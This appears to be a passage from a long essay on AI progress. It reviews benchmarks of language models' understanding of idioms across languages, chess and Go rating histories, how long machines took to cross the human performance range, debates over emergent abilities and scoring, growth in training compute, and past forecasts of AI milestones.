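The Fig-QA test, from *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2022), uses new comparisons instead of stock phrases. In one item, clothing "has the smell of a crowded gym", and the model must choose whether it smells pleasant or awful. According to *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023), people got 94 per cent right. RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook, reached 90 per cent, but only after training on 8,016 similar items.

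Progress on the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles about trophies and suitcases, was even faster. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original set scored 57 per cent in 2018, and a version of RoBERTa with extra training reached 90 per cent in 2019.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a survey whose contributors include some of the test's designers, concludes that solving the schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". One researcher had warned in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably find a way to beat the test, and the survey's first author was a graduate student when he built the first system to come close to human scores. The high scores therefore did not show how much the models knew about the world.

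### Do current models know the meanings?

In the simplest test, a model must identify the meaning of an idiom presented on its own. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, collected 64,660 idioms in six languages and gave models five possible meanings for each. A model scored a point only if it chose correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time. Guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91 per cent in English and Chinese and 88 per cent in German, but only 72 or 73 per cent in Korean, Arabic and Turkish. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Chinese, at 96 per cent.

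Newer models do well in many more languages. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) had native speakers choose 2,278 familiar idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. Given an idiom and four options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the figurative meaning 95 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 89 per cent. Even in the twelve languages and dialects with the least digital text, among them Yoruba, Kazakh and Javanese, they scored 92.5 and 84 per cent. These idioms were probably easier than those in Kim and colleagues' much longer list, because the native speakers chose ones in common use.

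Bangla has over 300 million speakers but few resources for training and testing language software. In *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?*, Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right meaning from four options 76 per cent of the time. The three wrong options were meanings of other idioms picked at random, so the questions were not especially tricky.

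The same researchers had models reword sentences to remove the idiom. Automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer ranked Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, first. Native speakers rated the rewordings of 25 idioms per model in each of two conditions, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 meant partly right or too literal. They rated Kimi K2 (1.44) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.38) above Phi-4-mini (1.15), so even the best models often lost some of the meaning.

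The most recent translation results are for Moroccan Arabic, or Darija. In Darija, someone with "dough in his belly" is evasive, and someone "cut from a tree" has no family. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 systems translated idioms, metaphors and proverbs into English. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each translation from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved the meaning. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of three native speakers.

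For expressions inside a sentence, GPT-4.1 (2025) averaged 3.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) averaged 3.7, where 4 means mostly accurate with minor nuances missing. The largest version of NLLB tested, a system Meta built specifically for translation, scored only 1.6. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.6 both improved to between 4.2 and 4.3 after seeing six examples. These scores may slightly overstate the models' ability, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had proposed many of the expressions.

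R'baiti and colleagues also asked models to choose between a literal translation and a figurative one. A guesser would score 50 per cent. These are the results for expressions on their own:

| Model | No examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 97% |

Six examples cannot teach a model hundreds of other expressions, so learning Darija does not explain the difference between Sonnet 4.6's scores in the two columns. The examples probably showed that the researchers wanted the figurative translation. They may also have let the model simply pick the option that sounded like natural English, which is usually the figurative one. Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, scored 89 per cent on choosing translations in context after six examples, although its own translations averaged only 2.2 out of 5.

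Opus 4.6 scored 50 per cent, exactly the same as three much weaker models, which suggests that it kept answering with the same letter. None of these percentages is a good measure of how many idioms a model understands, and the ratings of its translations are more informative.

### When the phrase could be literal

Choosing between a figurative and a literal reading is harder for models than giving an idiom's usual meaning. Older tests made this choice too easy because their literal examples often changed the idiom's wording, as in "he kicked the tin bucket". *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) introduced DICE, a test that keeps the wording the same, so models have to rely on context. It has 2,066 English sentences, half of them literal, using 402 idioms. One literal example is a warning to carpenters not to sand "against the grain".

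GPT-4o scored about 87 per cent on both kinds of sentence. Under the strictest scoring, which credits an idiom only if the model labels every sentence containing it correctly, it scored 49 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 60 per cent. Mi and colleagues conclude that models often fail to use context.

GPT-4o's strict score of 49 per cent reflects an error rate of about one sentence in eight, and does not mean that it misunderstands half the idioms. Each idiom appears in about five sentences, and a model that labels 87 per cent of sentences correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all five right about half the time (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). The score also depended on the wording of the question, and a single worked example raised it to 64 per cent.

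DICE may even be slightly too easy. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15 words, while the figurative ones come from existing collections and average 28. A model could use such differences to tell the two kinds apart without understanding either.

Almheiri and colleagues found a much larger problem in other languages. They put idioms into sentences and short dialogues, using some figuratively and some literally, and asked models to choose what the phrase meant from four options that included both meanings.

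| Languages | Use of the idiom | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian | Figurative | 97% | 99% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian | Literal | 35% | 40% |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic | Figurative | 97% | 99% |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic | Literal | 77% | 72% |
| Twelve with less digital text | Figurative | 87% | 95% |
| Twelve with less digital text | Literal | 59% | 53% |

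Both models lean heavily towards the figurative meaning. Mixtral, an older and generally weaker model with almost no such leaning, got 67 per cent of the literal uses right in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, nearly twice GPT-5.2's score. In real text, the figurative meaning is often a reasonable guess, since people who write "kick the bucket" rarely mean it literally. The models would therefore make this mistake less often in everyday reading than in a test with many literal uses.

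Native speakers averaged 94 per cent on the same questions for a tenth of the idioms in nine of the languages, even though "What does the phrase mean?" might also seem to ask for the dictionary meaning. The best commercial model in each language averaged 81 per cent. In Russian, native speakers scored 99 per cent and the best commercial model scored 65. The comparison did not include Chinese, which supplied almost half the items in the top group, so it is unclear how well people would do on the Chinese items.

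Pickard and colleagues ran a contest that tested the same choice with pictures. Programs read a sentence containing a phrase such as "bad apple" and ranked five images by how well they showed the intended meaning. Teams combined models, including some from the GPT-4 and Qwen families. The three best English entries put the right picture first 93 per cent of the time, which the organisers describe as human-level performance.

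That was 14 out of 15 items. On a larger set of 100 phrases, many of which the teams had seen in the opposite sense during training, the winning system scored 83 per cent and another system's score fell from 87 per cent to 48. The winning system in Portuguese got all 13 test items right but only 45 per cent of the larger set. Three teams noticed that their models tended to read phrases as idioms whatever the context.

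*PolyFrame at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2* (2026) describes a system entered in the follow-up contest. The system first decides whether a phrase is an idiom and, if so, replaces it with a plain synonym. Salton and colleagues proposed nearly the same method for translation twelve years earlier.

### Have the models only memorised the idioms?

Sceptics argue that models have memorised the meanings of common idioms and do not interpret them. Models' tendency to favour figurative readings fits this view, and so does an experiment by Kim and colleagues. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model could supply its last word, such as "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 96 per cent of memorised English idioms and 90 per cent of the others. In Turkish the figures were 86 and 72 per cent.

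Memory clearly helps, but GPT-4o still got most of the unmemorised idioms right. It may not have worked out their meanings itself, because a model that can't complete an idiom may still have read an explanation of it. Kim and colleagues also had each model rate how easily a reader could infer each idiom's meaning from its words. Models did better on the idioms they rated as easier to infer, and example sentences improved their scores, most of all in Korean and Turkish. Both findings suggest that the models use more than stored definitions.

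The meaning a language model stores for an idiom depends closely on the exact wording. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, compared the vectors that Gemma 2 2B produces for "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". Their similarity reached about 0.6 by the network's early layers, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. With "slice of cake" or similar variants, it stayed below about 0.45. Gomes chose these variants because they lack the idiomatic meaning, so the lower similarity is correct. A person might still guess the intended meaning of "a slice of cake", but the experiment did not test whether the model could.

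A model cannot have memorised expressions that were invented to test it. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given the definitions of ten invented expressions such as "to teleport Odysseus", correctly interpreted new uses of all ten. In one example, a teacher accused students of trying to teleport Odysseus by having AI summarise a novel, and GPT-4o explained that they were using a technical shortcut and missing the point of reading it. Ten expressions are a very small sample, and the model did not have to guess their meanings, but it did have to apply unfamiliar phrases to new situations, which it could not do from a stored list.

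Hosseini and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test in *FFE-Hallu*, checking whether six models could recognise fake Persian expressions. According to R'baiti and colleagues' summary, most had trouble telling real idioms from plausible inventions, and they often made up expressions when translating from English. Memorising a list of Persian idioms would be enough to reject the fakes, so the models failed here because they remembered too little.

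The best reply to the sceptics is that people have to memorise idioms too. They then have to judge from context whether the learned meaning applies.

Mi and colleagues proposed that a model that doesn't depend on memory should do equally well on literal and figurative uses. GPT-4o met that standard in English, scoring 87 per cent on each. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell far short of it in the other languages. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because models tested on DICE are asked directly whether a phrase is literal or figurative. A model that can tell the two apart when asked may still fail to do so unprompted.

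### Which kinds of mastery have models reached?

Models can now explain familiar idioms in widely spoken languages. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, but *Stands to Reason* (2025) found that the larger models in a family based on DeepSeek-R1 also reliably wrote accurate definitions, while the smaller ones often failed. Even strong models still sometimes fail to recognise whether a phrase is meant idiomatically, and misread literal uses that native speakers find easy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest models with scores here, had stronger successors by the end of 2026, so the best current systems may do better.

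How well models translate idioms depends heavily on the language. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were worse at finding an equivalent idiom in another language when that language was neither English nor Chinese. Letting a model reason step by step before answering helped. The studies that found word-for-word translation of idioms between European languages tested systems from 2022 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well today's models translate "kick the bucket" into German.

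Researchers have done much less testing of whether models use idioms aptly. Almheiri and colleagues had GPT-5 write dialogues containing each idiom, then had native speakers correct the dialogues. The speakers had to rewrite nearly everything in Emirati Arabic, Yoruba and Minangkabau, a language of Indonesia. That may reflect GPT-5's general weakness in those languages more than a problem with idioms. None of these tests measures tact.

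The Turing test comes closest to testing whether a machine can pass for a native speaker, since a judge has to decide from conversation alone whether a partner is human. For decades machines did badly. Jones and Bergen (2023) recount in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize. In a large online game in 2023, people talking to a language model correctly identified it as a machine only 60 per cent of the time, while they recognised other people 73 per cent of the time.

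Two years later, the same researchers reported a pass in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A pass shows that a model can sound human to its judges, but it is weak evidence that the model handles idioms well. A model can chat casually without using idioms, and judges may not test whether it understands them.

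## Was progress slow and then fast, or does the measure make it look so?

To someone following newspaper headlines, computer chess looked like four decades of failure and then a sudden victory. Progress on idiomatic language looks similar. Translation systems were still translating idioms word for word in 2022, yet a 2024 language model could pick the right meaning for nine out of ten English idioms. In chess, progress looked sudden mostly because people watched match results instead of ratings. It is harder to tell whether progress in language was sudden, because nobody kept ratings for it.

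### Steady ratings, sudden results

In this example, a champion's rating stays at 2800 while a program starts at 800 and gains 40 points every year, slightly more than real programs averaged. The Elo formula gives the program's expected score in each game. The last column shows its chance of winning a six-game match outright, assuming for simplicity that no games are drawn.

| Year | Program's rating | Gap to the champion | Expected score | Chance of winning a match |
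|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | −2000 | 0.001% | Almost nil |
| 20 | 1600 | −1200 | 0.1% | Almost nil |
| 40 | 2400 | −400 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 45 | 2600 | −200 | 24% | 3% |
| 50 | 2800 | 0 | 50% | 34% |
| 55 | 3000 | +200 | 76% | 85% |
| 60 | 3200 | +400 | 91% | 99% |

After gaining 1,600 points in 40 years, the program is still almost certain to lose. Over the next 20 years it becomes almost certain to win, although it improves no faster than before. The change is more abrupt in a six-game match than in a single game, because luck matters less over more games.

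The actual scores against champions changed over a similar period. In the results that Regan lists, they rose from 0 per cent for Deep Thought in 1989 to 33 and then 58 per cent for Deep Blue in its two matches, and to 67 per cent for Deep Fritz in 2006. In 2005, a machine called Hydra took 5½ points out of 6 from the grandmaster Michael Adams. Machines therefore took about 17 years to go from losing every game to winning clearly. The change happened in a single day, in May 1997, only if the measure is whether a computer had beaten the champion in a match.

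The ratings climbed faster once programmers moved to more powerful machines after the mid-1970s. Regan, judging by the quality of the moves in events from 1978 to 2015, concludes that progress was steady and that the early ratings of computers were "basically right". But his margins of error are wide. He puts Chess 4.7 at 2120 in its 1978 match against Levy, give or take 490 points, and an estimate that imprecise could miss a spurt worth several years of progress.

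The ratings for the 1950s and 1960s are even more doubtful, because AI Impacts found figures from 800 to 1200 without clear sources. If Bernstein's 1957 program played at 800, programs gained about 67 points a year up to Mac Hack in 1966, but only about 22 if it played at 1200.

The best continuous record is the Swedish rating list. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, it begins in 1984 with a commercial chess computer rated 1631. AI Impacts gives the top rating in July 2020 as 3558, an average gain of 54 points a year. This is faster than the long-run average for all chess machines, partly because the list started with a home computer at a time when the best special-purpose machines already played at 2200.

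AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for sudden jumps in this list and measures each in years of progress at the earlier rate. No jump between 1984 and 2018 reached ten years. The most notable, in 2008, equaled four years, partly because the testers moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a strong new version of Rybka appeared.

Whether the progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds by ten, so a steady gain of 40 points a year means that a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 26 per cent a year.

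Near perfect play, the rating scale can make progress look slower than it is. Regan argues that if an engine can sometimes draw against any opponent, there is a limit to how far any player's rating can rise above the engine's. For an engine that could draw one game in five against a perfect player, the limit would be about 380 points. He finds that rating gains do flatten over time.

### How long other tasks took

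Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts have estimated how long machines took to cross the human range in several other tasks. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives a rough figure for backgammon but no dates. The other estimates come from a series of pages published in 2020.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
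| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |
| Backgammon | | | About 20 |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Many of these dates are poorly supported. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes most of its dates from Wikipedia articles, which contradict each other. Its starting point is a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956, though it is unclear how well the program played. Its end point is 1994, when the world champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games with the program Chinook and then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook never beat him in a match.

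Early Go programs did not enter human tournaments, so estimates of their strength are informed guesses, as Grace (2020) acknowledges in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The date when programs passed the best humans is more certain. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. Under the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months. Even if the May version won by luck and was 300 points weaker than Ke Jie, the October version would have been stronger than him.

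*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes its starting date from private conversations with people who write programs for this fast-moving video game. Its end date is DeepMind's 5–0 win over a professional who finished about thirteenth in that year's world circuit, so the program may not have reached the top of the human range. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to issue commands faster than a person can.

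Image classification is the only task in the table where machines went from beginner to expert level in a few years. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the beginner's level on five people, some of them Korzekwa's colleagues and friends, whose error rates ranged from 11 to 26 per cent. It bases the expert's level on one person who had studied the categories and had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, which beat the median beginner. Another network beat the expert in 2015, with 4.5 per cent.

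Three years is a rough figure given these baselines, but no plausible choice of baselines would stretch it to decades. Image classifiers had existed for at least 14 years before one matched an untrained person, so they spent far longer below the human range than they did crossing it. In chess, by contrast, the first complete program already played like a beginner, so almost all of the slow progress took place within the human range.

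AlexNet also made a real jump, which did not depend on a pass mark. The best program in 2010 got 28.2 per cent of the pictures wrong. In 2011 every program got at least 25 per cent wrong, so the error rate fell by at most 3.2 percentage points that year. In 2012 it fell by at least 9.7 points, or three years' progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* does not count this as a major discontinuity, because it amounted to less than ten years' progress. However, the contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, too short a time to establish a trend.

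### Is the human range narrow or wide?

These crossing times matter to an old argument about what will happen when AI reaches roughly human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that people exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they deal only with other people. Both have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. He put them at almost the same point on a scale that runs from mice to far beyond humanity.

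Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains what this could mean for forecasts. If AI took ten years to get from mouse level to chimpanzee level, it might still go from an average person to Einstein in a day. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had once found this convincing and cited Go as evidence. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old only with a large handicap in its favour, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

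Alexander changed his mind about the evidence after seeing Grace's charts. AlphaGo did leap ahead of earlier programs, but those programs had been improving through the amateur ranks for decades. The description "never beaten a professional" didn't distinguish programs far below professional level from those close to it.

Grace also rejects the inference that AI should cross the range of human ability quickly because human brains are so similar. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and each can make a brain work worse without changing its overall design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares this to breaking a random piece of a machine, which is easy however hard the machine was to build. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* therefore calls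 the whole argument for a quick crossing "wrong".

This reply removes a reason to expect a quick crossing without giving a reason to expect a slow one. Grace accepts that differences between people reveal little about how hard it is to improve a machine. The case for a wide range rests on the crossing times, nearly all of which come from games. She concedes that board games may be exceptions, and that machines crossed the range quickly in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Watson took only two or three years to go from the level of the weaker *Jeopardy!* champions to beating the best, though she guesses that the full range from beginner upwards would have taken at least a decade.

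There is also a selection effect, which a reader of Alexander's post pointed out. People hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody stages a match in adding columns of figures, so a list of famous contests will contain mostly tasks in which machines moved slowly through the range of human ability.

Alexander suggested that the human range in chess may be so wide because brains did not evolve for the game and people play it very inefficiently. He compares a beginner to a child whose powerful computer runs only *Minecraft*, and who has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. But he noticed that this doesn't explain why progress through the human range also seemed slow in driving, which relies on eyesight and coordination that brains are good at. He also suggested that a machine can be superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others, and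 so spend years with an average score in the human range. GPT-5.2 fits that description when it reads idioms, since it handles figurative uses far better than literal ones.

Grace had her own reason to think that general AI might cross the range of human ability faster than chess programs did. By her figures, doubling the hardware adds only 30 to 60 rating points to a chess program (the historical data of Neil Thompson and colleagues imply about 73), while doubling the size of a human brain might add perhaps 300. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Because the correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, she took that to mean a gain of a little over two standard deviations in intelligence, which she converted into chess points. She describes each step as problematic. The calculation also assumes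 that a correlation found among brains of normal size would hold for one twice as big, which nobody has observed.

In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded on social media that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein. He added that AI had arguably reached the lower level only in 2024, and that the crossing had so far taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. The range of general ability is therefore wider than he once thought, but it may still prove much narrower than the range in chess. Language models are an awkward test of his original argument because they learn from text that people wrote, which helps them reach ordinary human performance quickly but may not take them beyond it as quickly.

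### Do language abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers had a similar dispute about how language models improve with size rather than over the years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper compared models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply.

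The example closest to idiom is the Word in Context test, in which a model must identify whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Bar-Hillel thought no program could acquire this skill when he wrote about the box in the pen. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its one-way design was the problem and suggested trying a model that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar one-way design, beat guessing in 2022 after training with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, eight times as many as GPT-3.

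The next largest PaLM model used about an eighth as much compute as the one that succeeded. There was no model in between, so we cannot tell from the results whether the ability appeared abruptly or grew gradually over that eightfold increase.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

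| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An exact-match score counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. On long answers, a model that improves from 50 to 70 per cent accuracy per token therefore seems to have learned almost nothing, while one that improves from 80 to 99 seems to have acquired a new ability. A reader who accepts a translated page only if all ten idioms are right would see the same effect, and a chess match also turns a steady gain into a sudden result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones before calling any ability emergent, and looking for measures that improve before the visible jump.

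Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of the tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answers was already rising while their scores stayed near zero. But they thought this only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this point by tracking models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese, during training. It used two continuous measures, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. With four options, a model that gives each 25 per cent has a Brier score of 0.75, and one that gives the right answer 70 per cent and the others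 10 per cent each has a score of 0.12. Both measures stayed flat until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved, just as the ordinary scores did.

That result counts against the strongest version of Schaeffer's argument, that the jumps would always disappear under a continuous measure. However, a curve that is flat and then begins to rise is less dramatic than a sudden jump from no ability to mastery. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a more abrupt change, in which several continuous measures of a small model's output, including its vocabulary and word lengths, shifted at the same time. It also notes that Schaeffer and his colleagues allowed for some genuine discontinuities. A shift in a small model's output does not show that useful abilities appear suddenly in large models.

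Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that continuous measures smooth out some of the jumps but not all. When researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, some abilities appear fully in some copies and hardly at all in others, yet the average across copies rises gradually. Averaging can therefore hide a real jump, just as a pass mark can create a false one. Berti and colleagues also argue that a sudden rise in the curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that showing emergence requires evidence of a new mechanism inside the network. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism for only a handful of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

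Detecting figures of speech was one of the tasks that improved most suddenly in BIG-Bench, the large collection of tests that supplied many of the original examples. This is the closest there is to direct evidence that models' handling of idioms jumped with scale, but it covers only recognizing figurative language. Whether an ability seems to jump also depends on which models researchers have observed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if people had only used large models, nobody would know that small ones failed, and the abilities would not look emergent.

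### The case for real acceleration

Even if ability grows smoothly with computing power, its growth can speed up when the growth of computing power does. Moravec argued in the late 1990s that stagnant computing power had held back most of AI. From 1960 to 1990 the cost of a typical research computer fell from the equivalent of millions of dollars to a few thousand, but researchers bought more machines instead of more powerful ones, so the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second). After 1990 the cost levelled off and the power doubled every year, which gives about 1,000 MIPS by 2000.

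Chess was Moravec's main exception. Because the game was prestigious, large companies lent their most powerful machines to chess researchers, who also built special hardware. By his doubling rule, an ordinary AI program in 1997 had about 128 MIPS. Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 400,000 MIPS or more, about 3,000 times as much. Chess programs therefore improved fairly steadily through decades when the computing power available to most AI programs did not increase.

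The 1 MIPS figure is a broad estimate. Lack of computing power was also not the only obstacle in translation, since more power would have helped rule-based systems little. But IBM switched to statistical translation, which could use the extra power, around 1990, just as Moravec's curve turns upwards.

Language models need far more computation than it took to beat chess champions. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. If one instruction does one operation, a computer running a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) would have needed about ten billion years. Researchers in the 1970s could not have produced a model of that kind on the machines they had, however good their ideas were.

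Training compute has also grown quickly since. The figures for GPT-3 and PaLM come from Wei and colleagues. The figure for the largest Llama 3.1 model is an estimate based on a common rule of thumb, which assumes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each training token. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Year | Model | Operations used in training |
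|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 |

This is a 116-fold increase in four years, or slightly more than threefold a year, whereas computing power in chess grew by only 38 per cent a year. At 242 rating points for every tenfold increase in computing power, crossing the 2,000-point human range in chess takes a little over eight tenfold increases. That would take nearly 60 years at 38 per cent growth a year and about 17 years at threefold growth. Language may not improve with computing power at the same rate as chess, but a field with the same obstacles could cross the human range in about a third of the time if its computing power grew threefold a year.

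Training compute has become a less complete measure since 2024, because developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and by letting them reason at length before they reply. Those changes could speed up progress without showing in the table. The idiom tests don't show whether they have, because the studies from 2024 to 2026 used different phrases, languages and scoring rules, so their results don't form a single series.

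## How have forecasts of language and other milestones done since?

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the board game Go replaced chess as the game that computers could not master. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, told The New York Times that year that it might take "a hundred years" or even longer for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19 years, and when the same reporter asked Hut about his forecast in 2016, he said he had been "way off", according to an article reprinted by Deccan Herald.

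### From a hundred years to ten

His pessimism was reasonable in 1997, because the methods that worked for chess failed at Go. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who wrote Go programs, explain that a Go player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess. Positions are also harder to judge, because a single stone is worth little and its value depends on which groups of stones will survive.

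From about 2005, Go programmers avoided the problem of judging positions by using Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many random games from the current position and favours the moves that most often lead to a win. By 2014 a program called Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional after starting with four extra stones. Schaeffer and colleagues rated this as very strong amateur play, noted that progress had slowed, and predicted only that programs would "eventually" match the best humans.

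Other people forecast dates. The forecasts by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, come from a *Wired* article excerpted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014). The other two come from Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016).

| Made in | Forecaster | Method | Predicted year | Error against 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | Judgement | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late |
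| 2007 | Hsu | Judgement | About 2017 | 1 year late |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Extended the trend | 2015 | 1 year early |
| 2014 | Coulom | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | Judgement | By 2020 | None, as a deadline |

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. One network suggests likely moves, so the program has fewer to consider, and the other estimates who will win from a given position (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). The first network learned from 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

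Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years. Brundage objected that nobody had properly surveyed the experts, and that he and others had publicly called Coulom's estimate too pessimistic. He thought Yamashita's extrapolation showed the value of following a trend, but conceded that progress slowed after 2011, so repeating it in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Hsu was nearly right about the year but wrongly expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role.

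Much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware. Its smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, by Brundage's reading of DeepMind's results. The largest had 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. The versions' ratings ranged from about 2200 to well over 3000. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s. If the two rating scales are roughly comparable, 800 points is more than nine years of progress at that rate. Coulom's estimate of ten years might have been fair for programmers working alone or in pairs, but DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people and Google's computers.

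### The surveys of AI researchers

These Go forecasts came from whoever a reporter or colleague happened to ask. Katja Grace of AI Impacts set out to survey a whole field for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016, she and her colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 replied, forecasting when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Between 24 and 52 people answered about each task.

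Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year when the average reaches 50 per cent.

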